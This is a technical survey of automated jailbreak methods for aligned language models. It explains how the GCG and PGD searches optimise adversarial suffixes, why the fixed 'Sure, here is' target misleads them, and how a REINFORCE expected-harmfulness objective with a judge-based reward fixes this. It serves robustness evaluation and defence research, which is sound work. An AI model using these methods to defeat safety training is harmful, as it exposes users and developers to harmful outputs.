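# REINFORCE and distributional objectives for adversarial attacks on aligned language models

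## Aligned models, adversarial prompts and how they are searched for

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. An adversarial prompt is an input that a search procedure has changed so that the model produces what it learned to refuse. To estimate how robust a model's refusals are, researchers write programs that find adversarial prompts automatically. Every such program needs an objective, a number it computes for each candidate prompt and tries to improve. In most of the early work, that number was the likelihood that the model would open its answer with one fixed, compliant-sounding phrase. Since 2025, a line of research has replaced it with quantities that depend on the whole range of answers the model might give. The best known is the average harmfulness of the responses. Its gradient comes from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning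 method that works from sampled outputs and their probabilities.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in $V$ a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

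$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Computing $P(y \mid x)$ for a given response is easy, since one pass of the model over the prompt and response gives every factor. Writing out the whole distribution is impossible because there are $|V|^m$ responses of length $m$, a number that soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. In practice, researchers learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

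Decoding is the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so in principle it always gives the same response to the same prompt. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually adjusted by a temperature $\tau$. It picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/\tau)$, where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for that token. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature concentrates them on the most likely tokens. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

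The greedy response often serves as an easily computed approximation of the distribution's mode, the most likely response, but the two can differ. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that A has three equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends on a response of probability 0.2, while the response that starts with B has probability 0.4.

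### Refusal as a matter of probability

"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use it for models that developers have fine-tuned not to generate harmful content. Developers usually do this by training the model further on human or automated judgements of which responses are better. According to Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, such training often instils a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

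Training of this kind moves probability from compliant responses to refusals, but a harmful response always keeps some probability because the function that converts raw scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. The amount that remains depends heavily on the request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests, with no adversarial changes, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds for each request. A second language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew more than one label. At temperature 1, with only the seed varying, the label changed for 12.6 per cent of requests on the most consistent model and 23.6 per cent on the least consistent. Even with greedy decoding, it changed for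 4.9 to 12.0 per cent, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

These figures need care because a switch from refusal to a partial answer counts as a change, and much of the wavering concerned copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether compliance does harm. Of 112 copyright requests, 89 per cent were unstable by Larsen's criterion (fewer than 16 of 20 responses sharing a label), against none of 15 requests about self-harm. More randomness did not mean more compliance, which was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0 per cent), perhaps because the text became less coherent. Refusal of borderline requests visibly varies by chance, but the chance of compliance with plainly harmful ones can be too small to show up in a handful of samples.

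Is a small probability a safe one? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason for doubt. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$, and score every sentence between $-1$ (very bad) and $+1$ (very good) on the behaviour in question. Aligning the model amounts to raising its expected score, which a small $\alpha$ achieves. A prompt, however, changes the weights. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of $P_-$, each one is evidence that the ill-behaved component is the one talking, and the model's next-token probabilities shift accordingly. The authors assume that the two components are distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence from $P_-$ adds on average more than some $\beta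 > 0$ to the log-odds in favour of $P_-$. It is then a theorem that for any positive $\alpha$, however small, some prompt brings the expected score as close as one likes to that of $P_-$ or below it.

The theorem does not fix the prompt's length, and a smaller $\alpha$ requires a longer prompt. In real tests, the search can usually change only a short stretch of text. Whether a short adversarial prompt exists for a given model, and how hard it is to find, are empirical questions. The mixture is also an idealisation, though Wolf and colleagues report some experimental support for it on LLaMA-family models.

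### What the tester may see and change

The searches relevant here assume white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box adversary as one who knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value. The tester may use all of this to plan but may change only the user's prompt, not the weights, the developer's system prompt, or the formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Zou and colleagues restrict the change further by keeping the original request intact and searching only over a span of tokens after it, called the adversarial suffix.

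Even a white-box tester cannot control which response the model samples, and knows only the distribution it is drawn from. Earlier work on image classifiers made the same distinction for defences that use randomness.

Developers have white-box access to their own models, as does anyone who studies a model with published weights. The need for this access limits what an outsider can do to a closed system, and Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) cite this limit in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* in arguing that publishing such methods does more good than harm. However, Zou and colleagues found prompts on open models that also worked on the closed models of 2023, with success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1 per cent on Claude.

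A judge is a model or rule that scores how harmful a response is. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. The judge usually scores one greedy response per prompt, a convention that Mazeika and colleagues adopted from earlier work for efficiency. For example, in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) tested attacks on 50 HarmBench requests and counted a success whenever the HarmBench judge gave a score above 0.5. They reported an ASR of 44 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 28 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

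### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Developers test their models with adversarial prompts to find and repair weaknesses before release. People still do much of this testing, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model will encounter. Automated searches could cover more situations and produce figures for comparing defences. Developers can also train a model to refuse the prompts that a search finds. A low attack success rate (ASR) could equally mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and all these uses assume that the model is robust.

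The same confusion arose earlier in research on image classifiers. In that field, an adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that still change the classifier's answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven owed their good results to what the paper called obfuscated gradients. These defences left the gradient undefined, random or numerically useless, so a search that followed it failed, and the designers mistook that failure for robustness. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around the problem and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed symptoms of a failing attack. The search is at fault if random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search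 finds none, or if an attack with no limit on the size of its changes has a success rate below 100 per cent.

Results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that language-model research has repeated the mistake of testing defences with weak attacks. They fitted an attack to each of 12 published defences, choosing among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12. The original evaluations had typically reused fixed lists of old adversarial prompts or run a generic search on a small budget.

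Nasr and colleagues also call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. The gap is sometimes small. Against one defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, their gradient attack reached 96 per cent and their reinforcement-learning attack 98. Still, although one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, a failed attack proves very little, so an ASR from a white-box gradient search is best read as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, leaving aside errors by the judge.

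Obfuscated gradients keep a search from improving its objective. A search can also improve its objective easily and still end with a model that refuses, because the objective measured the wrong thing. The newer objectives address this second problem, and a fair test of them changes the objective but not the search procedure.

### Two searches with a slot for the loss

Both of the procedures that researchers have used for this comparison attack the same problem. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of prompts that the tester may construct from the request $x$, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that is lower for a better attack. The task is

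$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \ell(\tilde{x}).$$

Trying every prompt is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, ten free positions allow about $10^{48}$ combinations. Tokens are also discrete, so ordinary gradient descent cannot move from one to another in small steps.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to choose which token replacements to test. It represents each token as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and differentiates the loss with respect to these entries. This gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if another token stood in a given position. From the most promising replacements across all positions, GCG draws a batch of candidate prompts, each of which differs from the current one by a single token. It then runs the model on every candidate to get the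 exact loss, because a swap is a large change and the linear estimate can be badly off. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next round, even if its loss is higher than the current prompt's.

Small differences in the search procedure can have a large effect on its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is nearly identical to GCG except that it fixes one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues measured how often each search made the model produce a prescribed text exactly, and found that AutoPrompt succeeded 25 per cent of the time and GCG 88 per cent.

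Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) has long been the default attack on image classifiers, where pixel values vary continuously. Geisler and colleagues carried it over to prompts in 2024 by making the prompt continuous as well. Each position holds a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, non-negative and summing to one, in place of a single token. The model can process such a mixture because it converts tokens to vectors anyway, and vectors can be averaged. A gradient step changes the weights freely, after which they may be negative or have the wrong sum, so a projection moves them to the nearest valid set:

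$$p_i = \max(s_i - \psi, 0),$$

where $s_i$ is the weight after the gradient step and $\psi$ is the number that makes the results sum to one. Weights of 0.9, 0.4 and $-0.1$, for example, become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The projection tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which helps, because the tester needs real text in the end. A second projection pushes further in that direction by limiting the quantity $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero only when one token holds all the weight. In each round the program also reads off the heaviest token at every position, computes the loss of that actual prompt, and remembers the best one so far.

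This last conversion is the difficult part of PGD. A mixture of tokens may have a very low loss but lose that advantage when each position is reduced to a single token, and Geisler and colleagues note that PGD can run for many rounds before it finds a better real prompt. However, each round takes little compute. Discrete searches typically need more than 100,000 model calls, too many for large studies or for use inside training. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, PGD ran about 28 rounds a second against 0.3 for GCG, and after 60 seconds per prompt their success rates were 87 and 83 per cent. The times for PGD are averages over 25 prompts run in parallel, and success was judged by a simple text-matching rule, so the four-point difference is weak evidence, though the difference in speed is harder to dismiss.

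Neither GCG nor PGD depends on what $\ell$ measures. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) write both as algorithms that take a loss and a set of responses as inputs. If the set contains only a fixed opening phrase and the loss is the negative log-probability of that phrase, the algorithms reduce to ordinary GCG and PGD. Using other losses and responses gives different attacks with the same search procedures.

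Both searches use the gradient of the loss to propose changes to the prompt and the value of the loss to choose which prompt to keep. Any numerical score is enough for choosing between prompts, but proposing changes this way requires a derivative with respect to the prompt. That derivative is easy to get for the probability of a fixed text. The harmfulness of a sampled response cannot be differentiated directly, because sampling a token is a discrete step that gradients do not pass through.

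## The affirmative-response objective and where it fails

The fixed text in most searches is a short phrase with which a compliant answer might begin, typically "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Write this opening as $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_M)$. The affirmative-response loss of a candidate prompt $\tilde{x}$ is the negative log-probability of the opening:

$$\ell_{\text{aff}}(\tilde{x}) = -\log P(y^* \mid \tilde{x}) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(y^*_m \mid \tilde{x}, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{m-1}).$$

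Each term is the cross-entropy between the model's next-token distribution and the token the tester wants in that position. The loss is zero if the model is certain to start with these tokens and grows without limit as their probability approaches zero.

The affirmative-response objective is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Its loss takes little compute and provides the gradients that GCG and PGD need, without generating text or running a judge.

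What the tester really wants is a prompt that draws out a harmful answer of any kind. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write that ideal as minimising

$$-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} P(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the set of all responses that a judge would count as harmful answers to the request $x$. The set is far too large to sum over. Sampling could estimate the total, but the search would need many samples for every candidate prompt, and harm often becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens. The opening is a cheap substitute, and a broader one than it looks, because its probability is the combined probability of every response that begins with it. The method is a bet that enough of those responses are harmful.

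### Why the first few tokens often decide the rest

The affirmative-response objective works when a model's refusals depend on how its answer starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found strong evidence of this dependence in the Llama 2 and Gemma models. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced the pretrained models, which had no safety training, to start their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective of the phrases they tested, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma 7B. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little except the first few tokens of its answers.

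Current safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues gave the aligned and pretrained versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their next-token distributions at every position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. When they forced the aligned models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens. A tester who can change only the prompt cannot supply these tokens directly, but can look for a prompt that makes the model likely to produce them.

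Two features of training explain the gap. People who write example answers rarely start to comply and then refuse, so the model sees few such reversals. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

A model with deep safety alignment would recover after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues moved models toward this by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made them more resistant to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a staged form of preference training. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 at positions 20 to 100 of a response, against 3.3 for the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models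 keep a usable internal signal of harm well into a response. The signal is clearest if one inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state there. As methods like these spread, the opening of a response will have less influence on the rest of it.

### Four weaknesses

A compliant opening can lead to a harmless answer. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG found a prompt that raised the probability of the target opening above 60 per cent on Gemma 1.1 7B. Measured by the loss, the attack had nearly succeeded, but the model continued with a harmless, almost mocking answer.

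Zhu and colleagues measured how common such failures are. They ran GCG on 50 requests against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled the 800 responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. By that standard about 90 per cent of the attacks failed on each model, though for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and usually produced an answer that stopped after the opening or missed the point of the request, sometimes through sarcasm. Prompts with a lower loss drew fewer refusals but more of these other failures, and over 80 per cent still failed. The success rate was not much higher when the researchers forced the models to start with the target opening, which removes the need for a search and is equivalent to a loss of zero.

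This result can be reconciled with the one from Qi and colleagues because they supplied the first tokens of actual harmful answers, which soon include some of the harmful content, while a generic opening includes none. The strict definition of success also matters. Zhu and colleagues report that commonly used judges accept many of the incomplete or insincere answers, and that on Gemma 2 a true success rate of 10 per cent could appear as almost 40 per cent.

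The loss is sometimes a useful guide to an attack's success. Najmuldeen and Mousavi attacked Llama 3 8B and versions of it that produce their output after only some of the model's layers. The full model had the lowest final loss and the highest success rate on HarmBench, at 28 per cent. The version with the fewest layers had about three times the loss and a success rate of 4 per cent. However, this comparison is between models, while a search has to choose between prompts for a single model.

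The standard phrase also suits some models better than others. Llama 3 tends to begin with "Here" where the standard target has "Sure, here". When Zhu and colleagues made this small change to the target and reran GCG, the final losses were lower and the success rates higher. Part of Llama 3's apparent robustness to the standard phrase is therefore due to its response style, and a ranking of models by their resistance to one phrase measures both style and robustness. A tester can easily choose a better phrase, though it takes some work for each model.

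A third difficulty is that the objective targets a single opening, although the model could give a harmful answer in many ways. Making harmful responses with other openings more likely does not lower the loss. It can even raise the loss, because probabilities sum to one and those responses may take probability from the target opening. Geisler and colleagues show that the affirmative loss is a special case of their REINFORCE loss in which the sampler always returns the target opening. Zhu and colleagues argue for a fixed target because the objective can then be computed exactly with little compute, whereas estimating it for a varied distribution takes many samples.

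In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem with searching for one suffix that works on many requests. The loss on a request can stay well above zero after the attack on it already succeeds. The search then keeps optimizing for easy requests, on which the attack already works, at the expense of the hard ones.

Finally, developers may learn to defend against this opening in particular. Geisler and colleagues expect them to give it priority because so many attacks use it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some already do, since newer models often begin with the target phrase and then correct themselves. They cannot confirm this without the training data, but other openings succeed on the same models, which is consistent with their suspicion. *Snare* (2026) presents TrapSuffix, a defence designed to mislead the suffix search. When GCG ran for longer against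 it, the loss continued to fall but the success rate stayed at 0 per cent.

Blocking a popular attack has some value even if others still work. But the attack's zero success rate could also come from a model that has only learned not to follow an affirmative opening with a harmful answer. Testing for this requires an attack with a different objective.

### Consistency

In research on image classifiers, this problem is called an inconsistent loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a better value always means a strictly stronger attack. An inconsistent loss is a separate fault from obfuscated gradients. They broke 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed specifically for them. Some of the original tests had used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so an attack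 could fail even with a perfect optimiser. Tramèr and colleagues list consistency among the lessons from five of the 13 defences.

For a language model, one natural measure of an attack's strength is the probability that the response is harmful. Let $O$ be the event that the response begins with the target opening and $H$ the event that it is harmful. Then

$$P(H \mid \tilde{x}) = P(O \mid \tilde{x})\,P(H \mid O, \tilde{x}) + \big(1 - P(O \mid \tilde{x})\big)\,P(H \mid \text{not } O, \tilde{x}).$$

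The affirmative loss depends only on $P(O \mid \tilde{x})$. Raising that probability strengthens the attack if harm is more likely after the opening than without it and both of those probabilities stay fixed. Under shallow alignment this is often roughly true. But every step of the search changes the prompt, which can change all three probabilities.

Suppose that under prompt A the opening has a probability of 0.60, and 3 per cent of the responses that begin with it are harmful, while none of the other responses are. Under prompt B the opening has a probability of only 0.05, but 30 per cent of all responses are harmful.

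| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Affirmative loss (natural logarithm) | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Probability of a harmful response | 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018 | 0.30 |

A has a much lower loss than B, so the search keeps A and discards B, even though B is almost 17 times as likely to draw a harmful response. At least 0.25 of B's 0.30 chance of harm must come from responses that begin differently, and these do not lower the loss. More computing time would not help. If the search improved A until the opening was certain, but still only 3 per cent of responses with that opening were harmful, the loss would be zero and the chance of harm would be only 0.03.

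A tester who scores only greedy responses might not notice the difference between A and B. Under A, the opening has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens must be the most likely one in its position. The greedy response therefore starts with the opening and then most likely continues harmlessly. The greedy response to B may well be a refusal, in which case both prompts would count as failures.

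These numbers are invented, but Zhu and colleagues observed something similar when they doubled the length of the suffix, which gives the search more freedom and generally lowers the loss. On Llama 2, where most failures were refusals, the success rate doubled from 13.0 to 26.1 per cent. It rose only from 12.8 to 16.4 per cent on Llama 3, barely changed on Llama 3.1, and fell from 11.2 to 9.5 per cent on Gemma 2. The better search helped where the model was still refusing, but did little where the affirmative opening no longer led to a harmful answer.

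### Repairs that keep a token-level target

The most direct repair is to choose a better opening. AdvPrefix, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, selects openings for each combination of model and request by two criteria. The model should be likely to continue the opening with a complete and sincere harmful answer, and the opening should already be fairly probable before the search begins. The criteria often conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is less likely to appear, so the method combines them in a weighted score. It can also aim at a set $S$ of several openings at once, with the loss

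$$-\log \sum_{s \in S} P(s \mid \tilde{x}).$$

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the shorter suffix when Zhu and colleagues changed the target but kept GCG as the search method.

| Model | Standard opening | One selected opening | Several selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
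| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 |

The paper's headline figure for Llama 3, a rise from 14 to 80 per cent, comes from a less restricted test in which the search could rewrite the whole prompt. Even the smaller gains are large given that only the target changed. The same judge helped select the openings and then scored the attacks, which could favour the method, but Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges.

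AdvPrefix brings the loss closer to actual harm but does not make it consistent. The method uses a hand-written prompt to estimate how the model will continue an opening, because the final adversarial prompt does not exist yet. Continuations under the two prompts are correlated, but nothing in the loss keeps the continuation harmful as the search changes the prompt. With one selected opening on Llama 3.1, refusals fell from 48.3 to 18.0 per cent of attempts, while insincere or off-topic answers rose from 18.1 to 33.0 per cent. The method also loses part of the affirmative-response objective's advantage, because it requires sampling and judging many responses before the search can start.

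Other repairs add a penalty for refusing. *Don't Say No* (2024) uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{DSN}} = \ell_{\text{aff}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{refusal}},$$

in which the second term penalises refusals and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The extra term gives the search a reason to avoid prompts that the model is likely to refuse, but an answer can avoid refusal and still be useless. With the standard opening, only 4 per cent of the attacks on Gemma 2 in the tests by Zhu and colleagues ended in a direct refusal, so there was little for such a penalty to remove.

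Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, try to deal with useless answers as well. Their loss has two stages, both of which keep the fixed opening $y^*$. In the first stage it is

$$\ell_1 = -\log P(y^* \mid \tilde{x}) + \alpha \log P(r \mid \tilde{x}, y^*),$$

where $r$ is a refusal that the model gave earlier. Minimising $\ell_1$ makes the opening more likely and makes it less likely that the model starts to comply and then refuses. Once the model's actual response begins with something close to the target, the search switches to

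$$\ell_2 = -\log P(y^* \mid \tilde{x}) + \beta \log P(c \mid \tilde{x}, y'),$$

where $y'$ is the beginning that the model has just produced and $c$ is the rest of that response. The second term pushes the model away from its latest continuation, in the hope that the next one will be more harmful. If refusals return for several rounds in a row, the search goes back to $\ell_1$.

TAO-Attack thus takes the model's own output into account, unlike the plain affirmative loss. But neither formula includes a measure of harm. The second can steer the search away from a particular continuation, but not toward a particular replacement.

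Xu and colleagues report that TAO-Attack reached success rates of 100 per cent on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, compared with 98, 54 and 92 per cent for plain GCG. I-GCG, an earlier method that varies the wording of the target and can change several tokens at once, also reached 100 per cent on all three, so this comparison cannot show which is stronger. TAO-Attack also changes how the search ranks possible token replacements, so its gain over GCG does not come from the loss alone.

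A better search can raise the success rate substantially without changing the loss on individual requests. Xiao and colleagues run several short searches instead of one long one, and choose among the resulting suffixes by giving extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. With GCG as the underlying search, this raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. A low success rate with the affirmative loss may therefore be due as much to the search as to the objective.

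### Still the usual choice in 2026

Researchers have known about these weaknesses since at least 2024, but the fixed opening is still common. Najmuldeen and Mousavi's October 2026 study of partial models uses it. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, also uses it, with a single compliant sentence as the target for its GCG suffixes. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) develops a faster, continuous version of GCG and also defines the task as maximising the log-probability of a given response.

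Part of the reason may be the software. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, attribute the slow spread of better methods to scattered code that researchers wrote for particular models and goals. Their toolkit offers 16 interchangeable losses, though its worked example for attacks on chat models pairs GCG with a fixed affirmative target. They note that alternative losses have proved effective against defences but have not become standard in the common benchmarks, and warn that this may create a false sense of security.

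*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defence against adversarial prompts that transfer between models. With "Sure, here is" as the target, its GCG attacks succeeded on 5 per cent of requests for undefended Llama 3 8B and 77 per cent for Mistral. The paper attributes the low figure to robust refusal behaviour that withstands even a white-box search. However, Zhu and colleagues also started from a low rate on Llama 3 8B and more than quadrupled it by changing only the target. The two papers used different judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but a 5 per cent success rate with this one target is weak evidence that the model's refusals are robust.

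## Expected harmfulness as the objective

In their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with a score for whatever the model actually answers. Let $R(y, x)$ be a number that rises with the harmfulness of the response $y$ as an answer to the request $x$. The attack searches for

$$\tilde{x}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[R(y, x)\big] = \arg\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y, x).$$

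The sum runs over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability. Geisler and colleagues call $R$ a reward, the usual term in reinforcement learning for a number that the optimiser, here the attacker, tries to raise.

This objective reverses the ranking of the two invented prompts in the discussion of consistency. If $R$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, prompt A has an expected reward of 0.018 and prompt B has 0.30, so the search keeps B.

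The judge scores each response against the original request and is not shown the altered prompt. If the altered prompt changes the subject, the response therefore scores almost zero, even when the model answers fully. The objective thus does not strictly need a limit on how far the prompt may change, although in practice the search usually edits only a suffix.

### Semantic, distributional, adaptive

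Geisler and colleagues claim that this objective has three properties. Each is easiest to understand by comparing the objective with one that has only the other two.

The objective is semantic because the reward depends on what a response means, not on its exact words. An objective can be distributional and adaptive without being semantic, as in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents, models that can use tools such as a calendar or an online shop. Its search draws several responses from the model at every step and averages over them, but its loss measures how likely the model is to write one exact string, such as the name of a tool, at some point in those responses. That is reasonable when the harm consists of calling a particular tool, but harmful advice has no single wording. Like the expected-harmfulness objective, *Semantic Representation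 Attack Against Aligned Large Language Models* gives up exact text, and it aims at varied responses with equivalent harmful meanings.

"Distributional" means that every response the model might give affects the objective. A search that ran a judge on only the greedy response would be semantic, and it would adapt to the model because the model generated that response. But it would miss changes in the other responses.

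An adaptive objective changes with the model under attack. Suppose a tester writes a library $L$ of answers in advance, scores each with the judge, and maximises

$$\sum_{y \in L} P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y, x).$$

This objective accounts for meaning and covers many responses, but it uses the same library for every model. If a model complies in a style missing from the library, the sum leaves that response out. The standard opening had the same problem with Llama 3, which tends to begin with "Here".

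The properties overlap, since an average over the model's own responses necessarily changes from model to model. "Adaptive" also has a narrower meaning here than in Tramèr and colleagues' work on image classifiers, where researchers studied each defence and redesigned the whole attack around it. Expected reward automatically adapts the responses that the search aims for, but a person would still have to deal with a defence that disrupts the search procedure.

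The score in the formula can measure properties other than harm. Geisler and colleagues point out that the same search would test factuality if it rewarded false statements, or unlearning if it rewarded revealing information that developers have tried to train out of a model. Their experiments cover only harmful requests, so these uses remain proposals.

### When expected reward is the probability of harm

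Under certain assumptions, the expected reward equals the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. Let $H$ be the event that the response is a harmful answer to $x$. The derivation starts from the definition of an expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y, x).$$

Expected harmfulness describes what users would get only if $P$ is the distribution they sample from, with the same system prompt, temperature and response length. Geisler and colleagues' attack cuts responses off at 128 tokens while it searches, so harm that appears later in a response does not count.

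The next step replaces the reward with a probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, P(H \mid y, x).$$

This assumes that the judge is calibrated, so that a score of 0.7 means the response has a 70 per cent chance of being harmful. For a fixed text, that chance could be the share of competent raters who would call it harmful.

The third step adds the adversarial prompt to the condition:

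$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, P(H \mid y, x, \tilde{x}).$$

The assumption here is that the prompt makes no difference to harmfulness once the response and the original request are known. This holds for a self-contained answer but can fail for a response such as "Yes, the second one", whose meaning depends on the prompt.

Finally, the law of total probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(H \mid x, \tilde{x}).$$

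This requires $H$ to be binary, meaning each response is either harmful or not. For a fixed request, maximising the expected reward is then the same as maximising the probability of harm.

The second step is valid if, among the responses to $\tilde{x}$ that receive a score of $r$, a share $r$ is harmful. The judge may then be wrong about individual responses as long as its errors cancel. But this condition has to hold separately for every prompt that the search compares, and the search produces strange prompts that draw strange responses. A judge that is well calibrated on ordinary conversations may not be well calibrated on these.

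If the assumptions hold, a higher value of the objective always means a higher probability of harm, which makes the objective consistent, unlike the affirmative loss. Geisler and colleagues claim this consistency only in the limit of infinitely many samples. They concede that the loss they compute in practice is not strictly consistent, because it uses a few responses, some of which do not come from the model's current distribution.

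### From a yes/no judge to a score

The HarmBench judge is a language model that reads a request and a response and answers whether the response is harmful. Geisler and colleagues turn this answer into a number by looking at the judge's next-token probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely spelling of "yes", ignoring capital letters, and let $q$ be the probability of the most likely token that is not a "yes". The reward is

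$$R = \sigma(\log p - \log q), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference of logarithms is the log-odds of "yes" against its strongest rival, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The expression simplifies to

$$R = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

For example, the reward is one third when $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.60$. It is 0.53 when $p = 0.40$ and $q = 0.35$, with the remaining probability spread over other tokens. In the second case, the judge's greedy answer is "yes" even though the probability of "yes" is below one half. The reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when the greedy answer is "yes", so thresholding it at 0.5 always gives the verdict used to compute the success rate.

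Geisler and colleagues found that the reward is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid helps explain this. A reward between 0.1 and 0.9 requires log-odds between about $-2.2$ and $2.2$, so neither answer can be more than nine times as likely as the other. A model trained to classify examples as "yes" or "no" lowers its training loss by becoming more confident in the right answer, so its log-odds tend to fall outside this narrow range. These confident scores are calibrated only if the judge is almost never wrong, but Zhu and colleagues found that common judges accept many incomplete or insincere answers.

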